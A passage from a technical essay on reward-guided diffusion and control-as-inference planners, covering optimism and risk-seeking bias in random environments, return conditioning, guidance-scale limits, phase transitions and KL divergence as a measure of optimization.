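
The best achievable value in the control problem was (1/β)·log E_p[exp(βR)]. Computing the same expression for each action separately gives its certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the tilt treats as equally good:

C_β(a) = (1/β)·log E[exp(βR) | a]

The trajectory tilt picks action a with probability proportional to p(a)·exp(β·C_β(a)). For A, the certainty equivalent is always 1. For B, it rises with β, from 0.6 when β is close to zero to 1 at β ≈ 0.45, 1.57 at β = 1, and close to 3 when β is very large. The rise comes from the variance term in the expansion used earlier for exact guidance, which for small β gives C_β(a) ≈ E[R | a] + (β/2)·Var(R | a).

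The objective is risk-seeking because it adds a bonus for uncertain returns, and the bonus grows with β. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) explicitly treats the exponent as a risk parameter. As the exponent approaches zero, the paper's objective becomes ordinary expected reward, and larger values favour risk. Raising β to get better plans therefore also makes the planner more risk-seeking.

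The harm depends on the payoffs. If every return is either 0 or 1, then E[exp(βR) | a] = 1 + (e^β − 1)p, where p is the action's chance of success. The tilt then always ranks single actions by p, so luck makes the plans overconfident but doesn't reverse the choice. In the example above, B overtakes A because B's prize is larger than A's sure payment.

### Holding the environment fixed

Levine describes the same problem for decisions that unfold over many steps. Let V(s′) be the value of reaching the next state s′. The trajectory tilt values an action by

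Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β)·log E[exp(βV(s′))]

One excellent outcome can dominate this average even when the other outcomes are likely and terrible. Levine interprets the formula as partial control over the environment, where the planner can change the odds of what happens next but incurs a penalty that depends on how far it moves them from the true odds. With even a little of this control, the planner would remove rare disasters from its plans.

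In its discussion of control as inference, the 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* calls the result optimism bias and illustrates it with a lottery. Everyone who won had bought a ticket, so conditioning on winning makes buying a ticket look like a good decision.

Levine's remedy is to keep the true odds and optimize only the choice of actions, which amounts to a restricted form of variational inference. The value of an action becomes

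Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

and the KL penalty applies only to the robot's choices. In the two-action example, this rule gives each action a probability proportional to p(a)·exp(β·E[R | a]). It delivers 0.84 at β = 1 and approaches 1 as β grows, as the last column of the table shows.

This form of control can never do worse than the prior in expected return. Imitation is always an option and has no penalty, so the best policy's expected return must exceed imitation's by at least the policy's own penalty. Raising β reduces the penalty for departing from the prior and cannot lower the delivered return. Over several steps, these guarantees hold only if the values account for the planner's own later choices. In the earlier corridor example, return fell because the advantages were calculated as if the robot would go back to its recorded behaviour.

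*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) places both rules in one family. It replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an extra parameter, and proves that this parameter sets the attitude to risk. Zero gives Levine's fixed-dynamics rule, one negative value gives the policy implied by the trajectory tilt, and positive values give cautious policies. If the environment is deterministic, every value gives the same policy. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the connection to continuous time. A single guidance scale combines the strength of the preference for reward with the attitude to risk, but a designer could use a separate number for each.

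*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) averages out luck in a different way, by weighting each whole policy by its exponentiated expected return. For a single choice between gambles, this matches the fixed-dynamics rule with a uniform prior. The two differ when the robot can return to the same state, because a policy drawn from Tolpin's distribution repeats its earlier action there, whereas under the fixed-dynamics rule the robot draws a new one.

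### Asking for a high return

Planners that condition on return, such as Decision Diffuser, can make the same mistake more abruptly. In the two-action example, every trajectory with a return of 3 contains B, so a planner conditioned on 3 always picks B and averages a return of 0.6. The tilt reaches that result only as β goes to infinity. If the planner is conditioned on 1 instead, it always picks A, the best choice.

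Choosing a modest target doesn't always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. The second action makes up a third of the actions in the trajectories with a return of 1. Imitating those trajectories gives an average return of −0.17, and more data would not change that.

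Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, construct a case in which no target return works. Suppose one action succeeds 90 per cent of the time but makes up only a tenth of the logged actions, and the other succeeds 10 per cent of the time and makes up the rest. The two actions then appear equally often in successful episodes, so conditioning on success chooses each half the time and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Imitation succeeds 18 per cent of the time, and always choosing the better action would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

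They also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and each step has a chance of at most ε of departing from its usual outcome. If a share α of the recorded episodes earned the target return, the policy falls short of the target by at most

ε·(1/α + 2)·H²

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With a hundred steps, the limit is 120, more than the highest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing about how much return is lost to rare surprises.

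Paster and colleagues identify which targets are safe. With unlimited data, a policy trained this way reliably reaches a target only if knowing the target gives no information about how chance events turned out. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups that reflect the robot's behaviour but don't help to predict the environment's next state. It then conditions on the average return of a group. On tasks where 1.0 is the best possible average, they report:

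| Task | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random element in the opponent's play | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates the expected future reward of each action, so it averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes. It solved the gambling game but did worse than return-conditioning on Connect Four, so removing the bias toward lucky outcomes doesn't guarantee a good policy.

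Ajay and colleagues tested Decision Diffuser on a block-pushing task in which a random action sometimes replaced the robot's own. As the probability of this rose from 0 to 15 per cent, Decision Diffuser's success rate fell from 84.7 to 41.3 per cent. They attribute the fall to return-conditioning. But Diffuser fell from 72.4 to 41.6 per cent and CQL from 73.2 to 42.2, so most of the loss may come from the task getting harder. Decision Diffuser also lost its lead over CQL, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it.

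### Which planners favour lucky plans

The main risk comes from generating outcomes together with actions and then rewarding the combination, as Diffuser does. Janner and colleagues define their problem with deterministic dynamics, where each state and action lead to exactly one next state, and the trajectory tilt is appropriate in that setting. In a random environment, however, the guide's gradient can raise the predicted return by changing planned states that depend on luck. The resulting bias at a given scale is probably milder than in the table above, because Diffuser's mean-return guide favours rare outcomes less strongly than an exact tilt does.

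A planner can have this problem and still score well on the usual benchmarks. Paster and colleagues point out that the standard locomotion tasks are deterministic or nearly so, which leaves a planner few lucky outcomes to exploit.

A planner that generates only states has the same weakness. If its plan shows the robot winning the gamble, the network that converts states to actions returns B, because B is the action that led there in the log. *DPDP* (2026) points out that this network favours the action most often recorded for a given transition and doesn't compare the actions' values. It also notes that recent planners use value only to rank whole plans, if they use it at all.

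Ranking sampled trajectories by return can select for luck even without guidance. Suppose the planner draws several trajectories from the prior in the two-action example and carries out the first action of the one with the highest return. With three draws, the robot collects 0.87 on average, because A usually beats a losing B. With seven draws it collects 0.79, and with fifty it collects 0.60, because the batch almost always contains a winning B. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that both guides whole trajectories and selects the one with the highest predicted return, so both steps could favor lucky trajectories.

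Guidance on single actions is safer if it uses a Q-function, which estimates the average future reward after an action. Lu and colleagues' planner weights actions by exp(βQ), so it averages a gamble's wins and losses before applying the exponential. The advantages that Frans and colleagues use are also differences between averages. These estimates can still be misleading when the log is small. If B appears three times in the log and wins twice, its estimated value is 2.

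### What replanning repairs

Because Diffuser replans after every action, the robot doesn't act on a false prediction for long. Suppose a robot that loses the gamble can turn back and still collect 0.8. B is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.24 and becomes the better action. A planner that replans can turn back because its next plan begins after the loss.

But replanning can't correct the first action, because the robot takes it before the outcome is known. If the robot faces the original choice a hundred times and makes a new plan each time, it collects about 74 on average at β = 1, while imitation collects 80. After each loss, the planner updates the current state, but the prior, the guide and the preference for lucky plans stay the same.

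*Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (Banerjee and Schneider, 2026) reports this kind of optimism in Diffuser when it plans for a robot searching for a hidden target with noisy sensors. A sensible search plan spreads its observations over the area, in case the first ones find nothing. Diffuser's sampled plans instead showed the robot finding the target right after the first observation, so the later actions did not cover the area properly. New observations update the robot's beliefs about the target's location, but the next plan can again show the same lucky discovery.

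### Planners for random environments

Banerjee and Schneider's solution is to leave future states out of the plan. Their model generates only a sequence of actions, given the robot's current beliefs. They train the guide on expected rewards instead of the rewards from particular episodes. On a line of 16 cells, the planner found the target with the minimum number of observations at both noise levels they tested. They illustrate Diffuser's optimism with sample plans but don't compare its search times with their own method's.

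A guide trained by mean regression differs from exact guidance when plans include their outcomes, but when plans contain only actions, the fixed-dynamics rule requires averaging over chance outcomes, which mean regression does. Training the guide to match the average of exp(βR) over individual episodes would bring back the risk-seeking preference.

Leaving out the states also has a drawback, because a fixed sequence of actions can't describe how the robot will react to events. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built an environment in which an agent can give up reward to reduce its need to react. A planner that optimized fixed sequences did this even though it replanned, and earned 0.33. Their method, which accounts for later reactions, earned 1. In 5,000 small random problems, it also outperformed the other inference methods when the environment was highly random, although some of them did better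 when it was nearly deterministic.

Another approach models the environment separately. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) train separate models of the policy and the world, then search for behaviour that works across several possible futures. They report better results on simulated driving tasks. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) keeps the trajectory planner and adds a second gradient from a learned model of the environment's transitions. This can discourage impossible transitions, but it doesn't remove the optimism bias, because a win that happens one time in five is still consistent with the dynamics.

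*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) lets the user choose the planner's attitude to risk at planning time. Its guide predicts a range of possible returns for a plan instead of only the mean. For a cautious plan, the sampler follows the gradient of the average over the worst outcomes, such as the lowest tenth, and for a risk-seeking one it uses the best outcomes. Both settings use the same trained model. Gong reports higher returns and fewer safety violations than earlier methods on two sets of risky tasks.

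Gong describes existing diffusion planners as risk-neutral. That is true of their stated goal, which is to maximize expected return, but an exact tilt over trajectories in a random environment is not risk-neutral. RS-Diffuser's plans still contain future states, so its cautious setting accounts only for the uncertainty that remains once those states are given. If B's result doesn't appear in the states, the guide predicts that B returns 0 in the worst tenth of cases, and a cautious planner picks A. If the states show that B has won, the predicted return is 3 even in the worst tenth of cases, and the cautious setting favours B, the gamble.

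## Does the scale run from imitation to maximization without a break?

Raising the inverse temperature β moves an ideal planner gradually away from its prior, and if the set of trajectories is finite, every trajectory's probability changes continuously. If returns are unbounded, however, the planner's distribution can become undefined beyond some finite β. When plans are long, the distribution can change so much over a small range of β that it appears to jump. The labels "imitation" and "maximization" also oversimplify the two ends of the scale. At β = 0 the planner copies demonstrators who may already have been optimizing, and in the limit of infinite β it finds the best plan its prior contains, which may not be the best plan possible.

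### What the demonstrators were already doing

Suppose the demonstrators started from some base behaviour p₀, such as random movement, and favoured high return with an inverse temperature β₀ of their own. The planner then learns the prior

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ)·exp(β₀R(τ))

and tilting it by β gives

q_β(τ) ∝ p₀(τ)·exp((β₀ + β)R(τ))

The planner's inverse temperature β adds to the demonstrators' own, β₀. In the three-trajectory example, treat the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 as the base behaviour and suppose the demonstrators worked at β₀ = 2. A planner that only imitates them (β = 0) averages a return of 0.83, compared with 0.11 for the base behaviour. Raising β to 1 gives a mean return of 1.46, the same as the β = 3 row of the earlier table. Getting back to the base behaviour would take β = −2. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* allows negative values for a different purpose, to handle learned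 rewards that are so wrong that high scores mean bad results.

Retraining adds inverse temperatures too. If an engineer guides a planner at β, trains a new model on the resulting plans and guides that model at β again, the ideal result is the original prior tilted by 2β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same algebra for language models, where replacing the reference model with the tuned one has the same ideal result as weakening the original KL penalty. In practice, weakening the penalty in stages beat a fixed penalty, but replacing the reference worked better still, perhaps because a new reference keeps the model near the good region that the previous round found.

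The data alone don't determine β₀, which measures how hard the demonstrators were optimizing. For any β₀, the prior p can be written as the base p·exp(−β₀R) tilted by exp(β₀R), so the value of β₀ depends on what one counts as not optimizing. The demonstrators may also have pursued a different reward R′, such as comfort instead of speed. The planner then samples from p₀·exp(β₀R′ + βR), and at low β the demonstrators' goal can still dominate.

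A log from several controllers is a mixture of tilts, so guidance also changes each controller's share of the plans. Suppose half the recordings come from the base behaviour and half from experts at β₀ = 5. Setting β to 1 raises the experts' share of the plans from 50 to 85 per cent and the mean return from 1.02 to 1.73. About nine tenths of that gain comes from the change in shares, so guidance mostly changes which controllers the planner imitates. The medium-expert logs in D4RL are mixtures of this kind.

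When the demonstrators are themselves optimizing, cooling (sharpening) the prior can raise return even with the guide switched off. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* studies distributions proportional to p^α·exp(βR), where α sharpens the reference model p and β tilts it toward reward. With the prior above, the exponent on return becomes αβ₀ + β. If the demonstrators pass the pillar on the right 88 per cent of the time because they prefer that side, squaring the prior raises that to 98 per cent, the same as doubling β₀ from 2 to 4.

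### The best plan in the support

*Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) uses the same tilted distribution to model decision-making and describes the limit β → ∞ as the perfectly rational actor. That actor maximizes only over the options in its prior. If no plan in a planner's support uses a side door, the planner won't use that door at any value of β, however short the route through it. If several plans tie for the highest return, the limit keeps them in their prior proportions, so a robot with equally good routes round the pillar still goes left half the time.

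The support depends on how the model generalizes. A diffusion model that fits a finite log perfectly can only return recordings from that log. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) credits Biroli, Mézard and colleagues with analysing this memorization as a "collapse transition" late in denoising. At infinite β, such a planner replays the best recorded episode, but Diffuser can join pieces of different recordings, so its best plan may beat every demonstrator.

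A sampler that adds Gaussian noise at its last step has the opposite problem. It gives every array of numbers some positive density, including plans in which the robot passes through a wall. If the return function rewards such a plan highly enough, the distribution will concentrate on it as β goes to infinity. At finite β, a plan is rare only because its return doesn't make up for its low prior probability. A plan whose log prior is 50 nats lower than a rival's needs 50/β more return to become as likely.

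Engineers who want the maximum often change the algorithm instead of raising the guidance scale. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of partly denoised samples and passes the rewards of finished samples back up it. One version chooses branches with probability proportional to their exponentiated value, and its output converges to the tilted distribution as the tree grows, provided the reward is bounded. A greedy version uses the same tree to search for a single sample with high reward. On text-to-image tasks, it matched best-of-n with as little as a fifth of the computation.

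### Where strong guidance really leads

Raising the guidance scale on a real sampler does not make its samples approach the ideal limit. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove this in *What does guidance do?* for classifier-free guidance with two classes of data that fill separate intervals on either side of zero. The sharpened target is the same at every positive weight, as with Decision Diffuser's return condition. But as the weight grows, a perfectly trained deterministic sampler concentrates its samples toward the outer end of the guided class's interval, because that end is farthest from the other class.

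On the way there, the sample swings past the edge of the data and returns as the noise falls. It therefore passes through regions where the model had little training data, and errors there can stop it from coming back. For any level of score error, Chidambaram and colleagues construct an example in which a large enough weight sends almost every sample outside the data. The weight needed grows only about as fast as √(log log(1/ε)), where ε is the error. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ less than doubles that expression, so in these examples better training barely raises the safe limit. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the largest weight at which the sample doesn't swing out and return.

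Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, prove that with perfect scores and sufficiently small steps, samples approach the target class's support at any guidance weight of 1 or more, for both deterministic and noisy samplers. Their proof requires each class to fill a bounded convex region, though their experiments suggest that convexity may not be necessary. They attribute implausible samples at high weights to score errors or coarse steps.

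A similar argument applies to a return guide. At a distance d outside a convex set of plans, with noise variance σ², the score pulls the plan back with a strength of at least d/σ². At guidance scale s, a guide whose slope never exceeds L pushes the plan out with a strength of at most sL. The two balance at a distance of at most sLσ², which shrinks to zero as the noise disappears. A sampler that takes too few steps near the end can finish before it has closed this gap, which is larger at higher s. If the model's estimate of the score is inaccurate, it may not pull the plan back at all.

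Coarse steps can produce what looks like a phase transition in the guidance scale. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) describes a prior with three clusters in a row and a sampler guided toward the middle one. With strong guidance and coarse steps, the middle cluster splits in two and its samples move toward the outer clusters. The split depends on the step size as well as the scale, so it comes from the numerical method rather than the tilted distribution.

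Large image models also keep producing more than one kind of output at high guidance weights. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B on prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types at a weight of 1. Raising the weight increased the share of one type but didn't eliminate the other. At the highest practical weights, samples can therefore leave the data and still not settle on the best option, and neither failure occurs in the ideal limit. A return-guided sampler can also fail to settle because it never moves between distant groups of plans.

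### Smooth changes and a sudden end

For finitely many trajectories with finite returns, each probability under q_β is one exponential divided by a sum of exponentials. The sum is never zero, so every probability is a smooth function of β. The mean and variance of the return and the KL divergence are therefore smooth in β too.

The most likely trajectory can still change abruptly. In the three-trajectory example, it is the poor one until β = 2.25 and the excellent one from then on. The decent trajectory is never the most likely. An engineer who inspected only the most likely plan would see the return jump from 0 to 2, although the mean return at that point is 1 and rising smoothly.

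Unbounded returns can cause a real break. Take a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ², and let the return be R = x². The tilted density is proportional to

exp(−x²/(2σ²) + βx²)

For β below 1/(2σ²), this is a Gaussian with variance σ²/(1 − 2βσ²). At 1/(2σ²) the exponent is zero everywhere, and no rescaling can make the total probability one. With σ² = 1, the approach to the break looks like this:

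| β | Variance, which equals the mean return | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 1.20 |
| 0.49 | 50 | 22.5 |
| 0.50 | no distribution exists | – |

In Dandapanthula and Boffi's example, the return is −x² and the variance is V/(1 + 2βV), which stays finite for every positive β. If the return is x² instead, the variance is V/(1 − 2βV), which grows without bound as β approaches 1/(2V). From that value on, the tilted distribution can't be normalized and the control problem has no optimum, because spreading out further always adds more return than the KL penalty subtracts. The proof that the tilt is optimal excludes such cases by requiring a finite normalizing constant Z, a condition that *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) also states.

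*Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses the term "neurotic breakdown" for a controller whose exponential cost is finite at one value of the risk parameter but infinite at a larger one. Control theorists call the risk-seeking counterpart "euphoric breakdown", and this is what happens in the Gaussian example.

If very high returns become rare more slowly than any exponential, Z is infinite for every positive β, so the break moves down to zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) points out that some distributions can then reach an arbitrarily high mean return within any KL limit, however small. One way is to move a tiny amount of probability to an enormous return. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the mean return can rise like this without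 any gain in what the designer wanted. The language-model rewards they measured appeared to have light tails.

A planner with a finite horizon and bounded rewards has bounded returns, so its ideal tilt exists at every β. A learned guide's output is not necessarily bounded. If it grows at most in proportion to the input, as in many simple networks, a prior with Gaussian tails still falls off fast enough for the tilt to exist at every β. A guide that grows quadratically can reach the break shown in the table.

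### Why long plans make the change steep

Suppose a plan either follows the usual style of behaviour or commits to a better style for all T of its time steps. The better style has prior odds of exp(−cT), because fewer demonstrators keep it up as the plan gets longer, and it earns gT more return. Under the tilt, its odds become

exp(−cT)·exp(βgT) = exp((βg − c)T)

The odds are even at β = c/g, whatever the length of the plan, but they change faster around that point as T grows. With c = 0.5 and g = 1, the better style has these probabilities:

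| β | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0.45 | 38% | 0.7% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 0.60 | 73% | 99.995% |

Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes an increase in β of 4.4/(gT), which is 0.44 for the short plan and 0.044 for the long one. The function is still smooth at T = 100, but an engineer who tried β = 0.4 and then β = 0.6 would see entirely different behaviours.

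The change is steep partly because the plan is long and partly because the robot commits to one style for the whole plan. If it could choose the better style separately at each step, with prior odds of exp(−c) each time, the share of better steps would go from 48 to 52 per cent as β went from 0.4 to 0.6, however long the plan. A sharp change is therefore more likely to come from a narrow bridge that the robot must either cross or avoid at the start than from a gait it can adjust at every step. An engineer could detect such a crossover from the variance of return before knowing its cause, because the mean return rises with β at a rate equal to that variance. At the midpoint, the variance due to the choice of style is (gT)²/4, or 25 at T = 10 and 2,500 at T = 100.

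For a planner like Diffuser, T is the length of a plan rather than of the whole episode, because it makes a new plan after every action. With a horizon of 32 steps, β would have to increase by about 0.14 for the 10-to-90 crossover.

A real guidance scale may not show the crossover. If the guide is trained on the mean return, the random-walk formula (with a return difference of gT in place of 1) gives the better style half of the plans at s ≈ 5.2 when T = 10, although the ideal tilt needs only β = 0.5. At T = 100, the required scale is about 2 × 10¹⁹. The change is also gradual, since raising the better style's share from 10 to 90 per cent takes a 22-fold increase in s at either length. At T = 100, the better style also has a prior probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²², so no log would contain an example from which to train the model or the guide.

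### Phase transitions in the tilt

Physicists study the long-plan limit in many-particle systems by reweighting each history by exp(−sK), where K is the history's activity, meaning how much its particles move. *Perspective* (2013), a review of the glass transition, explains that a sudden change in the reweighted ensemble as s varies is a phase transition among trajectories. If return is defined as −K, this ensemble is the tilted distribution and s is β. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) and *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021) use the shared mathematics to connect such ensembles to regularized control.

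Such transitions occur in some physical models. *First-order dynamical phase transition in models of glasses* (2008) studies simplified glasses in which a particle can move only when its neighbours allow it. In the limit of long trajectories, mobile and frozen trajectories coexist at exactly zero bias, so an arbitrarily small bias selects one or the other. In such a system, the break would lie at the imitation end of the guidance scale. The transition is less sharp in finite systems. *Rare-event trajectory ensemble analysis reveals metastable dynamical phases in lattice proteins* (2013) reports a transition in a simulated protein that is rounded by the protein's limited size and the limited length of its trajectories. Neither study involves a planner, but they show that behaviour can change sharply with β when trajectories are long and their steps are strongly linked.

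A jump can also occur with only a few options if the prior changes along with β. Genewein and Braun consider a decision-maker who faces two tasks equally often. One action earns 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise earns 0.7 in both. The decision-maker tilts a shared prior separately for each task, and the prior must equal the average of the resulting behaviours. When β is low, the best solution is always to compromise. Genewein and Braun find a phase transition at 1/β ≈ 0.55, where the compromise and the specialized actions are equally good:

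½·(e^β + 1) = e^(0.7β)

The solution is β ≈ 1.80. Just above this value, the decision-maker never compromises and takes the right specialized action 86 per cent of the time, so average reward jumps from 0.70 to 0.86. The jump disappears if the prior is fixed. Genewein and Braun instead alternate between tilting the prior and replacing it with the average result. An engineer who repeatedly retrained one planner on its own guided plans for both tasks would be following the same procedure.

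Researchers have also looked for temperature transitions in language models, where temperature sharpens or flattens the model's own probabilities without any reward. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found two abrupt-looking changes, near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5. It says the one near 0.5 is better understood as a crossover, partly because a model that samples words by frequency alone shows it too. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites evidence for a transition between repetitive and incoherent text in GPT-2 and Pythia, but reports no apparent transition in its own artificial language. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), which studies randomly generated grammars, the transition is continuous in finite systems and sharp only in the limit of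 infinitely many hidden symbols.

### The choice made during denoising

A different transition occurs inside every sampling run, whatever the value of β. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analyse a dataset with two equally common points, −1 and +1, like the two routes round the pillar. Without shrinking, the score at a noisy value x is

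(tanh(x/σ²) − x) / σ²

While the noise variance σ² is above 1, the score pushes every plan toward the midpoint. Once σ² falls below 1, the midpoint becomes unstable and the score pushes plans to one side or the other. Small random fluctuations when σ² is near 1 largely determine which side a plan ends up on.

The formula has the same form as the control law in Kappen's two-slit example, which has the noise strength times the time left before the wall in place of σ². That controller starts steering toward one slit once this product falls below 1. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) shows that the same equation describes a simple model of a magnet, which has no preferred direction when hot but develops one as it cools.

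A tilt toward return adds a separate term to this equation. If the right-hand route earns Δ more return, exact guidance replaces tanh(x/σ²) with tanh(x/σ² + βΔ/2). In the magnet, noise corresponds to temperature and the tilt to an external field that favours one direction. The noise falls during every sampling run, while β stays fixed. A plan that suddenly commits to one side during denoising is therefore not evidence that behaviour changes suddenly with β.

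According to *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a noisy sample in a high-dimensional space almost certainly belongs to a single class after the moment of commitment. The conditional and unconditional scores then agree, so the guidance term vanishes. This helps explain why guidance can reproduce the correct target in high dimensions even though it distorts the one-dimensional examples of Chidambaram and colleagues.

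### Distance in nats

The KL divergence from the prior is better for comparisons across tasks than the guidance scale or β, and it also applies to samplers whose distribution isn't a tilt of the prior. According to an inequality in Jianfeng Lu's lecture notes, no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the probability of any kind of plan changes by at most ten percentage points.

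Best-of-n provides a reference scale. Rank each plan by the share u of the prior that it beats. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which leads to the KL formula used earlier for planners that pick the best of a batch:

∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹·log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact when no two plans tie and an upper bound otherwise (*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, 2024). With only three trajectories, ties are common. Best-of-100 gives 3.14 nats, against 3.62 from the formula, and more draws cannot raise it above 4.61. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) develops tighter estimates that use the prior probability of the selected output.

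Best-of-n also comes close to the ideal trade-off between return and distance from the prior. In the same example, best-of-100 has a mean return of 1.63, compared with 1.67 for the tilted distribution with the same divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that for long sequences of independent symbols, best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution if n grows exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to sequences in which each symbol depends on earlier ones. A planner at 5.9 nats has moved about as far from its prior as it would by picking the best of 1,000 unguided plans.

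Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a related measure called optimization power. It is the number of times one must halve the space of possible outcomes to get down to the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) also measures an optimizer's power by the number of halvings, in bits. If shares are measured by probability under the prior, the excellent trajectory in the example is in the top hundredth, which takes 6.6 halvings. Always choosing it gives a KL divergence from the prior of 4.61 nats, which is also 6.6 bits.

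The two measures differ when the outcome is partly random. A single draw from the prior has zero KL divergence but averages 1.44 bits of optimization power, because some draws are lucky.

| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | KL of best-of-n (bits) | Average optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 16.7 |

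A measured divergence also limits what a planner can be doing. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the fact that reaching a region of prior probability ε with probability 1 − η requires a divergence of at least

(1 − η)·log(1/ε) − h(η)

where h(η) is the entropy of a biased coin and never exceeds 0.69 nats. A planner that has moved 5 nats can produce a one-in-a-million kind of plan at most about 41 per cent of the time. For the better style in the 100-step example, reaching 99 per cent takes at least 49 nats.

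The divergence depends on the starting prior, and unlike inverse temperatures, divergences don't add. If the demonstrators worked at β₀ = 2 and the planner at β = 1, the demonstrators are 0.92 nats from the base behaviour and the planner is 0.30 nats from the demonstrators. The planner is 2.49 nats from the base, about twice the sum of those distances. A planner can therefore be close to the learned prior even when the total optimization is large.

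KL distance also doesn't measure how much of the change serves the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on language models and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL to achieve a similar result. The paper advises against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize, since a model can change in ways unrelated to reward. In a random environment, most of a planner's KL can also come from predicting lucky outcomes rather than from choosing better actions.

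Reporting the return alongside the divergence partly solves this problem, because the tilted distribution has the smallest divergence possible for each mean return. In the three-trajectory example, a planner that always chose the decent trajectory would have a return of 1 and a divergence of 2.41 nats. The tilted distribution with the same mean return has a divergence of only 1.27 nats, so nearly half of that planner's departure from its prior was unnecessary for that return.

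## Does any setting turn the planner into an agent?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes something an agent. Some ask whether treating a system as if it had goals helps predict its behavior. Others ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, whether it searches for good plans, or whether it returns to a target after being pushed off course. Under all of these views, no positive value of the inverse temperature β marks the point where a planner becomes an agent. Zero is the only setting that stands out, and only under certain conditions.

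### Predicting the planner from its goal

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The first applies the laws of physics, and the second assumes that the system will work as designed. The third, the intentional stance, treats the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". He applies the strategy to people and chess computers, but also to clams and thermostats, so even very simple systems can qualify.

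Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward when a system falls short. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They compare a system's choices with those of a soft-optimal policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected return) and assumes that it will make its later choices in the same way. For a single choice, their score is

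max over β of E[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

where π_β is the soft-optimal policy, n is the number of available actions, and the average runs over the system's real choices. The score is the number of nats by which the best-fitting soft-optimal policy beats random guessing as a prediction. A mouse that can go left or right, and goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69.

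Suppose a planner chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with an even prior. Its tilted distribution is itself a soft-optimal policy, so the score depends only on β. An observer who starts with even odds between "this planner pursues the return" and "this planner chooses at random" needs about 3 nats of evidence to be 95 per cent sure, because 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1 and e³ is about 20.

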